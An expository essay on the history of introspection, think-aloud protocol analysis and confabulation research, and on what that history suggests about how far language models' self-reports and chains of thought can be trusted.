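# What the history of introspection-based AI design teaches about trusting model self-reports

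## Verbal reports as evidence about a mind or a program

A verbal report is a person's or program's statement about its own thinking, used as evidence about that thinking. A chess player explaining a move gives one, as does a doctor explaining a diagnosis. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce similar text. A model asked why it recommended a particular drug will output a fluent paragraph of reasons. Researchers use the term "self-report" for a language model's verbal report about its own reasoning, states or dispositions.

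Developers now use models' self-reports as evidence about how the models work and whether they are safe, but the text alone may not show how much that evidence is worth. The paragraph about the drug might record what produced the recommendation, or it might just be the sort of paragraph people write when asked that question, and the two can look identical.

AI researchers have relied on verbal reports before. From the 1950s to the 1980s, they wrote programs based on what people said about their own thinking. They first used recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles. Later they interviewed specialists and put the rules they stated into advice-giving programs called expert systems. Meanwhile, psychologists ran experiments to find out when such accounts are true and when people make them up. Both efforts followed an earlier, rather discouraging attempt to base the whole science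 of psychology on people's reports about their own minds.

### The introspective laboratories

Introspection is how people learn about their own present or very recent mental states, in a way that nobody else can. Wilhelm Wundt, who set up the first psychological research laboratory at Leipzig in about 1876, used it sparingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Founders of Experimental Psychology*, Wundt's subjects might only signal when a sensation appeared, or say whether one musical tone seemed higher than the last. Wundt thought complex thinking had to be investigated in other ways, such as by studying language and myth.

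Edward Titchener, who trained with Wundt and became the leading introspective psychologist in the United States, wanted much fuller descriptions and believed that untrained people could not give them. Schwitzgebel (2004), in *Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended*, works through the manual of some 1,600 pages that Titchener published for laboratory students between 1901 and 1905. In one exercise, two whistles sound together at about 1,584 and 1,980 hertz. Listeners can often hear a third tone two octaves below the lower whistle, at 396 hertz, which is the difference between the two frequencies. On the standard view, this tone arises in the ear itself. Students started with this easy case and went on to fainter ones. The instructor could check their reports by playing several comparison tones and asking which came closest to the tone they said they heard.

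Training in introspection could be very long. Schwitzgebel repeats a story that Wundt took no data from anyone who had done fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the number as 50,000. Both cite the same 1953 article by the historian Edwin Boring, which gives 10,000.

Even with practice, the timing of introspection remained a basic worry. In 1830 the philosopher Auguste Comte had argued that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. William James recommended looking just afterwards, while the memory was fresh. Wundt objected that people can then report only what they happen to remember, and that bits of other, associated experiences can slip in. Later work on verbal reports involves the same trade-off. A concurrent report, given during the task, may disturb the thinking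 it describes. A retrospective report, given after the task, does not disturb the thinking but may omit steps or add ones that did not occur.

In the usual telling, a quarrel over whether people can think without images discredited the method. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg said that introspection had shown them thoughts with no image. Wundt and Titchener disputed this, though on rather different grounds, as *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* points out. In his 1911 article *Imageless Thought*, the psychologist James Rowland Angell described "one considerable party of psychologists" as holding that a good deal of thinking happens without discernible images. Everyone agreed that evidence should decide the matter, but the only evidence anyone offered was introspective, and there was no equivalent of the comparison tones. The Open Encyclopedia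 of Cognitive Science describes the result as a "my introspection against yours" standoff.

Titchener had also argued against one obvious outside check, comparing observers' reports with what they had been shown. Critics at a meeting of experimental psychologists had cited experiments with very brief displays of letters, in which observers reported letters that were not there and missed many that were. Titchener (1912), in *The Schema of Introspection*, replied that the observers were describing an experience and not a set of letters, so a description could be very wrong about the letters and still be completely right about the experience. His point is logically fair, but it is ruinous in practice because it takes away evidence that might have exposed a bad description.

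In the same article, Titchener wrote that introspective data "tell us nothing of mental causation". A good observer could describe what passed through consciousness, but the psychologist then had to infer what caused what. So the best-known American defender of trained introspection did not think it could answer the question "why did you do that?", which people now ask language models.

Not everyone accepts that there was a deadlock. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people beepers that go off at unpredictable moments and has them report what was in their minds just before the sound. According to a blog post, *Imageless Thought* (2006), he went back over the old debate and concluded that the introspecting subjects had agreed that some thoughts come without images. Hurlburt has a stake in this, since some of his own subjects report such thoughts and he would like other psychologists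 to take them seriously. If he is right, the subjects' reports were more consistent than the theories psychologists built on them.

Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only outward behaviour, had little patience with either side. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, declared that introspection "forms no essential part of" psychology's methods. Karl Lashley, writing in 1923, said behaviourism had inherited reflexes from physiology, habit from animal psychology, and "a horrible example" from introspective psychology. Yet he saw no valid objection to using introspection as a source of clues in a first survey, so long as psychologists followed it with "the chain and transit of objective measurement", a reference to land surveyors' instruments. On this view, a report can suggest a hypothesis about what is going on inside someone, but confirming the hypothesis requires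 evidence other than a report.

### Why AI researchers went back to verbal reports

Lashley's second complaint was that the psychology of his day had hardly anything to offer on how people solve problems. By his count, sensation, perception and feeling took up 66 per cent of an elementary textbook. Thought took up 9 per cent, and more than half of that was again about sensation and imagery.

Behaviourism did not fill this gap in a form that a programmer could use. Someone who wants a computer to prove theorems has to specify what it should try first and what it should do when that fails. Suppose two students write the same proof in ten minutes, but one works forward from the premises and the other backward from the conclusion. You couldn't detect this difference from their proofs or their times, but you might by listening to them talk as they work.

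Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver dates from the late 1950s, turned to think-aloud transcripts, which record what a person says while solving a problem. Psychologists also call these transcripts protocols. Subjects only had to keep talking, so they did not need Titchener's training in analysing experience into elements. Newell and Simon then coded each transcript step by step and tested a model of the thinker against it, a method called protocol analysis. Simon later worked out with the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson which kinds of report can be trusted.

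Protocol analysis treats the transcript as one more piece of behaviour that the model of the thinker has to account for, whereas in Titchener's failed use of verbal reports, the observers were supposed to be expert witnesses. Cognitive science has broadly kept to the approach of protocol analysis. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when a person's account conflicts with the best model built from behavioural and neural evidence, researchers side with the model and treat the conflict as an interesting fact about introspection.

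### What can be right or wrong with a report

People sometimes give invented accounts of their own reasons or states and believe them. Psychologists call this confabulation. Careful questioning will not necessarily help, because someone who confabulates, unlike a liar, does not know the truth and so cannot let it slip.

Even a true report can be poor evidence. Suppose a colleague asks Maria, who is absorbed in her work, whether she is hungry. She glances at the clock, sees that it is half past one, and says yes. She has eaten nothing since seven and is in fact hungry, so her report is accurate, meaning that it is true of her, however it came about. But it lacks grounding, because she based it on the clock and not on the hunger it describes. She would have given the same answer after an enormous late breakfast.

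As long as Maria keeps regular hours, counting how often she is right about being hungry won't show whether she is going by her hunger or by the clock. To find out, someone would have to change one but not the other and see which her answers follow. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report.

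Explanations can also be assessed for faithfulness, which means naming the factors that actually produced the answer or action. Suppose Maria says she went to the canteen because she was hungry. She was hungry, but she went because a friend was going, and would have gone even on a full stomach. Her explanation is therefore unfaithful. A faithful explanation may still lack grounding. A man who says he is irritable because he slept badly may be right, but he may also just be repeating what everyone believes about bad sleep.

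If a man's wife could have said the same thing about him, his report is not evidence of privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. A philosophical tradition going back at least to Descartes holds that people cannot be wrong about some of their own mental states, but early laboratory psychologists thought introspection difficult and prone to error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two groups may have had different judgements in mind. Philosophers tended to discuss simple ones, such as "I'm having a visual experience of redness", while the psychologists asked whether one sensation was exactly twice as intense as another. A person could have privileged access to a pain but not to the reasons for a choice.

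### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then processes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes a new list for each token, using that token's list from the layer below and the lists for earlier tokens. Each list that a layer computes is called an activation. The model uses the top layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the picks are.

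Developers determine how a model's layers calculate by training it first to predict a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people, and then to give the kind of answers they want. The text includes many human accounts of thinking, so a model can convincingly describe how a *person* would have done a task whether or not anything similar happened in its layers. Self-reports may not all be imitation, however, because the layers can draw on activations from earlier tokens, which allows internal states to influence a report. Only experiments can settle whether they influenced a particular one.

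Researchers can test a model's self-reports much better than Titchener could test those of his observers. They can record the model's activations, alter them, and run the same question again as many times as they like, which was not possible with the graduate students who listened to whistles for Titchener.

### Three kinds of self-report

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers, and it is the closest thing the model has to a concurrent report. Unlike most human thinking aloud, it feeds directly into the answer and can change it, as notes on scrap paper can, because each new token depends on the text so far. But the model also does a good deal of calculation for every token that is never put into words, so an answer may depend on something that the chain of thought leaves out.

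Other self-reports are explanations that a user requests afterwards, and these resemble retrospective reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote six rhyming lines and then listed six steps, including jotting down words and phrases and reading the poem aloud several times. It could not read anything aloud, and it did not write a chain of thought first, so it had no drafts to adjust. The description correctly stated that the poem rhymed in pairs of lines, but that is evident from the poem itself.

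Comșa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading, in which "thinking about the key characteristics" of elephants might refer to activations that represent those characteristics, but they conclude that imitation of human self-reports is by far the most plausible explanation. They aimed to clarify a concept, and their few sample outputs from 2024 cannot show how often models give false explanations when asked. The samples do show that fluency is weak evidence of accuracy, since the false steps read as well as the true one.

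The remaining kind is a general self-description, a statement about what the model is like or tends to do, such as "I avoid giving risky medical advice," rather than about a particular answer. Contemporary philosophers mostly doubt that even people can directly introspect their own character traits, and psychologists have found that people sometimes know those traits poorly. A language model's self-description may also repeat something from its training text.

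A model's self-report can also be wrong. When Comșa and Shanahan asked an earlier model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and in some runs it confused the setting with body temperature. They then told the model it had a sampling temperature and asked whether the current value was high or low. The model answered correctly when the temperature was low, citing how consistent and unadventurous its recent responses had been, but it gave a garbled denial to the same prompt when the temperature was high.

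Comșa and Shanahan argue that a correct answer of this sort can count as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the model's text, which then affects its answer. That seems right by their definition, and this causal link makes the report grounded. But the link does not give the model privileged access, since anyone who read the same responses could have made the same guess. The single correct answer is also weak evidence of grounding, because a model that always answered "low" would have been right too.

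## Programs written from think-aloud transcripts: the General Problem Solver

A single answer about a temperature setting gives researchers very little to check. Someone who talks through a puzzle for twenty minutes makes a few hundred short remarks, and a program meant to explain that person's thinking has to go through matching steps in roughly the same order. Newell and Simon built their research on comparing such remarks with a program's steps.

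Newell and Simon's first well-known program, the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw, found proofs in symbolic logic by following only the more promising lines. In *Human Problem Solving*, an article based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, Simon and Newell put the search for one of its harder proofs at about 50 branches. Trying everything would have meant examining a number of possibilities hundreds of digits long. The program showed that a machine could do a job that takes thought in people, but not that people do it the same way. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed that a program explains a piece of behaviour if it generates that behaviour. They also admitted that they could not yet compare the Logic Theorist with people in detail, because the available human subjects had worked on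 somewhat different problems.

Newell and Simon therefore collected their own transcripts of students talking as they worked on logic problems. Newell had earlier analysed recordings of what air-defence crews said to each other over the telephone, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Newell, Allen*. He and Simon thought they could see a common pattern in what the students said, and they built their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), around it.

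### Means-ends analysis

The pattern was means-ends analysis, a way of working backwards from what is missing. Someone who wants to hang a picture needs a hole in the wall. A drill makes holes, but the drill's battery is flat, so they first need to charge it.

GPS compared its current symbolic expression with the goal expression and picked out an important difference. It then consulted a table listing the rules likely to reduce each kind of difference. If one of those rules fitted the current expression, GPS applied it and made the comparison again. Otherwise, it set up a subgoal of getting the expression into a form that the rule would fit, and worked on the subgoal by the same method. When a line of work failed, it went back and tried another rule.

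In a 1961 paper, *GPS, a program that simulates human thought*, Newell and Simon set part of one student's transcript beside the program's trace, a printout of its goals and steps on the same problem. The student had twelve rules for rewriting expressions and had to turn

(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)

into

not (not-Q and P).

Student and program both began with a rule that keeps one half of an "and" expression and throws the other half away. Both gave it up, because one half has no Q, the other has no P, and the goal needs both letters. They turned to a rule that merges two halves sharing a term. That rule requires "or" where this expression has "implies", so they used yet another rule to make the change, which gave

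(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q).

The merging rule still did not fit, since one half now had not-R and the other had R.

GPS also differed from the student, who changed both halves of the expression at once, while GPS changed one and then the other. When the two Rs failed to match, the student decided that he should have changed only the left half, and went back to correct the earlier step. GPS instead applied the same rule again to the current expression. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to the student's correction.

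This is limited evidence, because it comes from one student and the program's own designers judged the match. But a looser theory, such as "students work towards the goal", would have fitted the whole transcript, and nobody would have noticed that the correction needed explaining.

The claim that GPS was a general problem solver held up less well. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, points out that programmers had to write a new table of differences for every type of task, so the general part of GPS was fairly small. He also cites a 1974 study by James Greeno of the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. People solved it in short runs of forward moves, with little sign of the stacked subgoals that GPS would have used. By 1971 Simon and Newell were calling means-ends analysis, the centre of their theory for a decade, a special case.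 What the logic students said may have been a fair guide to how they did logic, but it was a poor basis for a general theory of human problem solving.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The most thorough analysis in the 1972 book concerns a sum in disguise:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the rest. It helps to number the columns from the right.

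Column 1 is 5 + 5, so T = 0 with 1 to carry. Column 2 is L + L plus the carried 1. Twice any number is even, so R is odd. In column 5, O + E gives O again, so E must be either 0, or 9 with a 1 carried from column 4. T is already 0, so E = 9, and column 5 carries a 1 to column 6, where 5 + G + 1 = R. G can't be 0 either, so R is at least 7. Since R is odd and 9 is taken, R = 7 and G = 1.

Column 3 adds A + A and ends in 9, so column 2 must carry a 1 and A must be 4. L + L + 1 is therefore 17, and L = 8. In column 4, N + 7 must equal B + 10, so N is three more than B. The unused digits are 2, 3 and 6, and only 6 and 3 differ by three, so N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2. The sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

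There are 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine letters. Simon and Newell estimated that a person testing five a minute would need a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They attributed this speed to working on whichever column has the fewest unknowns left. They found that solvers fill in the digits in roughly the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, and finally N, B and O.

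That regularity supports the explanation, and researchers can observe it without a transcript because the solvers write the digits down. It also comes more from the puzzle than from the people, since any solver who avoids guessing will follow much the same order. Simon and Newell more or less concede this when they describe the transcript as revealing the structure of the task.

Thinking aloud adds the steps between one digit and the next. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, print the opening remarks of Subject 3. He says that each D is 5 and "therefore, T is zero". He asks himself whether there are other Ts, answers no, and notices another D on the other side. Then he mentions two As, two Ls and three Rs, and settles on "2 L's equal an R". He remembers the carried 1, concludes that R "has to be an odd number", and explains why.

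So Subject 3 states his results, and often the arithmetic behind them, but says little about how he chose what to work on. He does not explain why he went on to the Ls when he had just mentioned the As, or why he dropped the D on the far side. According to Waterman and Newell, people often leave out the steps that direct their attention or memory, such as finding a column to work on, and an analyst may notice the gap only when trying to build a complete model. The omission matters because choosing the right column is what reduces the problem from a month's work to ten minutes.

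### From a transcript to a program that runs

To fill such gaps, Newell and Simon used a method that Ohlsson divides into four steps. The analyst first works out the solver's "problem space", meaning the kinds of fact the solver uses and the moves that produce new facts. Subject 3 had four main moves: process a column, assign a value to a letter, list the values a letter could have, and test whether a digit is allowed.

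Next, the analyst treats each remark as the result of one of these moves and draws a problem behaviour graph. Each box, or node, shows what the solver knows at one moment, and the line to the next box represents a move. Time runs from left to right. If the solver returns to an earlier state, the analyst draws that state again lower down and continues from there. Subject 3's graph starts with D = 5. Processing column 1 leads to a box with T = 0 and a carry of 1, and processing column 2 leads to one in which R is odd. He then goes over column 2 again to justify his conclusion, so the graph continues on a lower line.

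In the third step, the analyst looks for what the boxes before each kind of move have in common and writes it as a rule. These if-then rules form a list called a production system. One of Subject 3's rules is roughly this: if a letter has just received a value, find a column containing that letter and process it. The computer goes down the list, carries out the first rule whose "if" part is true, adds any new fact to its stored facts, and starts again at the top.

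These rules have to supply the steps the solver left unsaid. In the printed example, T = 0 leads to no other column, so one rule picks R from the list of letters still to be found, and another finds column 2, which contains an R. Picking R is a sensible guess, because Subject 3 had mentioned R just before he turned to that column, but he never said he was trying to find R's value. R also appears in columns 4 and 6, and the simplified rules do not explain why he started with column 2.

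Finally, the analyst runs the program and compares its trace with the graph. Newell and Simon called this the moment of truth. If the rules leave out a necessary step, the program stops or goes the wrong way, however reasonable the rules looked on paper. A subject might sincerely say "I just saw it", but a programmer can't use that remark until someone proposes a process that would produce the seeing.

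Analysts count the share of steps in the transcript that the program's rules cover, but that figure means little by itself. As Waterman and Newell observe, one could write a separate rule for every box in the graph, and the program would reproduce the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. A good system has far fewer rules than boxes, so analysts also look at the ratio between the two.

Subject 3's model did not reproduce everything he did. The simplified rules that Waterman and Newell print would need additions to reproduce his second pass over column 2. The session also supplied 70 examples of what Subject 3 concluded from a column given what he already knew. Analysts had written two different programs for processing a column, and neither fitted all the examples.

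Even a perfect rerun would show only that the proposed process was enough to produce the behaviour. Subject 3 might have used a different process that produced the same remarks. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the rules came from the transcript they had to reproduce. Predicting what he would do on a new puzzle would have been a stronger test. Waterman and Newell list prediction among the tasks of protocol analysis, but say that analysts had so far done little beyond describing behaviour and deriving rules from it.

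### Objections and replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of his examples was a transcript from Newell and Simon's work in which a chess player remarks that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through possible moves one at a time. Dreyfus accepted that the second part looked like a search. But the player had first "zeroed in" on the rook, and Dreyfus thought this depended on a sense of the whole position that the player could not put into words and a programmer could not reduce to rules. Subject 3's transcript has a similar but smaller gap, since he does not say why he chose the Ls.

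Simon and Newell had an answer to part of this. They said that step-by-step programs with the perceptual abilities such programs supposedly couldn't have already existed, at least as designs, and they cited Simon's earlier work. That answers the claim that no such program could exist, but it leaves open whether people work that way. They admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about where a problem space comes from. But they rejected the idea that the real thinking is over once a person has a problem space. If it were, everyone would find the second puzzle of a kind trivial, and people don't.

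Critics also complained that the tasks suited the method. Simon and Newell had tested their theory in detail on chess, logic and letter arithmetic, which are all highly structured and symbolic. When someone works out that T is zero, the thought is almost a sentence already. People don't recognise faces or balance bicycles in sentences, so thinking aloud while doing either would probably produce a short transcript.

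Later researchers applied the method to less structured tasks. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) describes a study in which Ronald Hamel asked architects to think aloud for up to two hours while designing a play facility for children. One architect considered a water tap, wondered whether children would rather have something to play with, switched to a tub, and then worried about the mess in winter. Hamel found that the architects repeatedly analysed a problem, proposed a solution, carried it out and evaluated it, although many architects believe that they design through an unstructured flow of ideas.

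So what the architects said while working did not fit what many of them believed about their work in general. Van Someren and colleagues also advise against asking architects how they design, since they may recite the formal methods they learned in training. Still, Hamel's result is weaker than a running program would have been, because he chose his categories from a model he already had in mind, and four categories that broad would fit much of human activity.

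The 1972 book devotes 95 pages to one person's 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD. Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that analysing a single attempt at a problem can take 10 to 30 hours. The result describes how one person solved one puzzle. Another person may solve it quite differently, and nobody found a way to average two sets of rules. Ohlsson concludes that modelling individuals step by step overfits the theory to "local and largely meaningless variations". He knows of no recent published study that uses all four steps of the method.

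This is a serious objection if the aim is a general theory of problem solving. It matters less to someone checking whether one person's account of a particular piece of thinking is right, because the local variations are what they need to examine. The cost is a problem for both purposes.

The people who decided that a mumbled phrase counted as "process column 2" were the same people who hoped to find column-processing. Waterman and Newell wanted a computer to do this coding, partly to save time and partly to replace an analyst's judgement with fixed rules. Their program, PAS-I, took the transcript in short phrases and searched each one for key words. From "each D is 5", it extracted the fact that D equals 5. It then grouped neighbouring facts and moves, and tried to infer what the solver had not said. It treated every fact as the result of some move, so if R = 7 appeared without explanation,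 it searched for a chain of moves that could have produced it. Finally, it drew the graph.

PAS-I worked only on letter arithmetic, and a person still had to transcribe the tape and break it into phrases. It could not interpret remarks such as "I'm only two numbers short, aren't I?" It applied the same rules to every phrase, which removes one source of bias, but Waterman and Newell had supplied both its vocabulary and its list of possible moves. PAS-I could describe a solver only as someone searching a problem space, so its graphs could not show that this description was right. Waterman and Newell also had not checked whether the program could have drawn a different, equally good graph from the same words.

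Language models have now removed most of the labour of coding transcripts. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had considered. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each. At that rate, the full set of 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose coding best matched theirs, coded the full set in under two hours for $74.

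All seven models tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two humans agreed with each other, though the gap was modest for the best models. The old worry about theorists doing the coding still partly applies, because both human coders were authors on the paper, and the authors also wrote the ten worked examples that showed the models what to do.

Wurgaft and colleagues had enough participants to check whether talking changed how people thought. They had another 60 people play without being asked to talk. The people who talked took longer, at 125.1 seconds against 117.7, and solved 49 per cent of the problems against 53 per cent, though the difference in problems solved fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking seems to have slowed people down without changing how they solved the problems. The researchers discarded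 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task.

The graphs also bear on the idea that Newell and Simon drew from their logic students. Only 9 per cent of attempts included a subgoal, such as trying to make 12 in order to double it, and 58 per cent of the players never set one. Unlike GPS, these players seem to have searched forwards and rarely worked back from the goal. The true share of attempts with a subgoal could be higher, though, because the graphs show only the subgoals that players mentioned.

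## Experiments in which people gave wrong reasons for their choices

Nobody asked Subject 3 why he moved on to the Ls, and he never said. Outside the laboratory, though, when people ask about each other's thinking, they mostly ask for reasons, such as why someone took a job, got divorced or dislikes a colleague. By the 1970s, survey researchers had been asking strangers such questions for decades, and most people answered without hesitation.

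Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that this fluency is misleading because people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When people have to explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it and give that as their reason. For example, suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has merely asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

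People learn many of these theories about causes from their culture, and the theories are often correct. If a stranger punches a man, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the punch, but a bystander could give the same explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about themselves that nobody else does, including what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do. They called this mental content and distinguished it from mental process. For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name at once but have no idea how they retrieved it. One acquaintance insisted that he did know, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this didn't explain how he retrieved his uncle's surname.

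### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

In the best-known study, interviewers running what they called a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying and failing to influence people's choices with smells. They found it again with 378 people and four different nightgowns.

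The choice was odd, since there was no good reason to prefer any of the stockings. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the task "rather strange and contrived". *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading, makes the deeper objection that critics of introspection have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself. A shopper might correctly describe feeling each pair in turn and settling on the last, without knowing what made them prefer it. The article also argues that the critics have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back.

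These seem fair points in defence of introspection, but the interviewer wanted to know why the shoppers had chosen that pair, and their answers still left out something that had affected the choice. Titchener would not have been surprised, since he thought introspection could not reveal mental causes.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions that some of the pairs were meant to influence. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 per cent to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when the experimenters asked why they had said Tide, students answered that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

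"My mother uses Tide" may well be true and may even partly explain the student's answer. Judging by the averages, about half the students who gave a prompted answer would have given it without the prompt. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factors they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people could be right to name something else as more important. Many of the reasons people gave might therefore be incomplete rather than false.

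In one study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Some saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and others saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the man had affected these ratings. They said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him, which reverses cause and effect.

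People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Ninety students rated a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside and others with the projector out of focus. Neither problem changed the average ratings, but 55 per cent of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 per cent said this about the poor focus, so most of that group were right. However, the experimenter had just apologised for the viewing conditions, and some students may have complained because he seemed to expect it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that this objection undermines Nisbett and Wilson's data generally.

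None of these studies shows how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

### The unpublished evidence

Nisbett and Wilson also relied on a good deal of unpublished evidence, some of it from interviews after Nisbett's earlier experiments. In one of these, experimenters gave insomniacs a dummy pill and told them it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. The experimenters expected the insomniacs to blame the pill for their restlessness, worry less and fall asleep sooner. By their own estimates, the insomniacs did fall asleep 28 per cent faster. When the experimenters asked why, the insomniacs mentioned an exam that had gone well or a problem with a girlfriend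 that was clearing up. Almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pill.

The social psychologist Elliot Aronson wrote in a letter that subjects in his experiments typically found his theory very plausible for other people but not for themselves. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the investigators behind several published experiments to ask how closely people's reports of their feelings had matched their behaviour. Only three replied that they still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. The published articles had not reported these correlations, which Nisbett and Wilson took as evidence that the others were no better.

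*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research "selective and incomplete". The insomniacs may also have been right when they told interviewers that they never went through the reasoning about the pill that attribution theory proposed. That theory explains behaviour by the causes people assign to their own feelings. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, suspected that Nisbett and Wilson's article served partly to defend it. People behaved as the theory predicted, but their answers gave no sign of the reasoning it proposed, which put the theory in some difficulty unless people cannot report their reasoning.

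Nisbett and Wilson replied that, whatever the insomniacs were thinking, the instructions about the pill made the difference between the groups, and the insomniacs did not mention those instructions. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but readers had to take the interviews on trust, and interviews of this kind are weaker evidence than the studies with a full design and numbers.

### Could an outsider have guessed the same reasons?

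Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where people's reasons come from, as well as whether they are right. If subjects work out their reasons from shared theories, an observer given only a general description of the situation should come up with the same ones. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than such an observer's guess.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran this test with women who read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each woman rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered questions such as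 how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The experimenters calculated the true effect of each factor by comparing the average ratings given by women who had read different versions. They then used correlations to measure how well the reports, the guesses and the true effects matched. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

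| Rating | Subjects' reports and observers' guesses | Subjects' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The women's reports were accurate for the intelligence rating, where everyone knows that good academic results count, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the women's reports had little or no relation to the true effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes.

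Smith and Miller, however, thought that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed this study and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their mental processes. The published correlations are imprecise because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one pair per factor. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with almost any true value.

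Averages also hide differences between individuals, where privileged access would be most likely to show up. A woman who cared far more than most about the car accident might have known it, but the experiment couldn't show whether she did. She read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how she would have rated the applicant without the accident.

A match between the subjects' answers and the observers' also doesn't show how the subjects arrived at theirs. The women might have remembered their real reasons, which happened to be the ones most people would guess. The observers might have imagined reading the file and noticed how they reacted. But a match does show that the report adds no information for anyone who could have made the guess. This matters because we usually ask people for their reasons to learn something we couldn't have guessed.

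Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. Nisbett and Wilson's treatment of an older experiment shows the problem. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

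Fewer than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Everyone who had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord credited the twirling, though he had established that it didn't help. One subject, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that this image might have helped him, but they classed it as an intermediate result and therefore not as the process. It is hard to see what report from him they would have accepted as a description of the process. Researchers now run similar hint experiments on language models.

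By that standard, Subject 3's remark that R had to be odd was not a report of process either, and neither is most of what is useful in a think-aloud transcript. Newell and Simon could easily have accepted this, since they worked out the process themselves.

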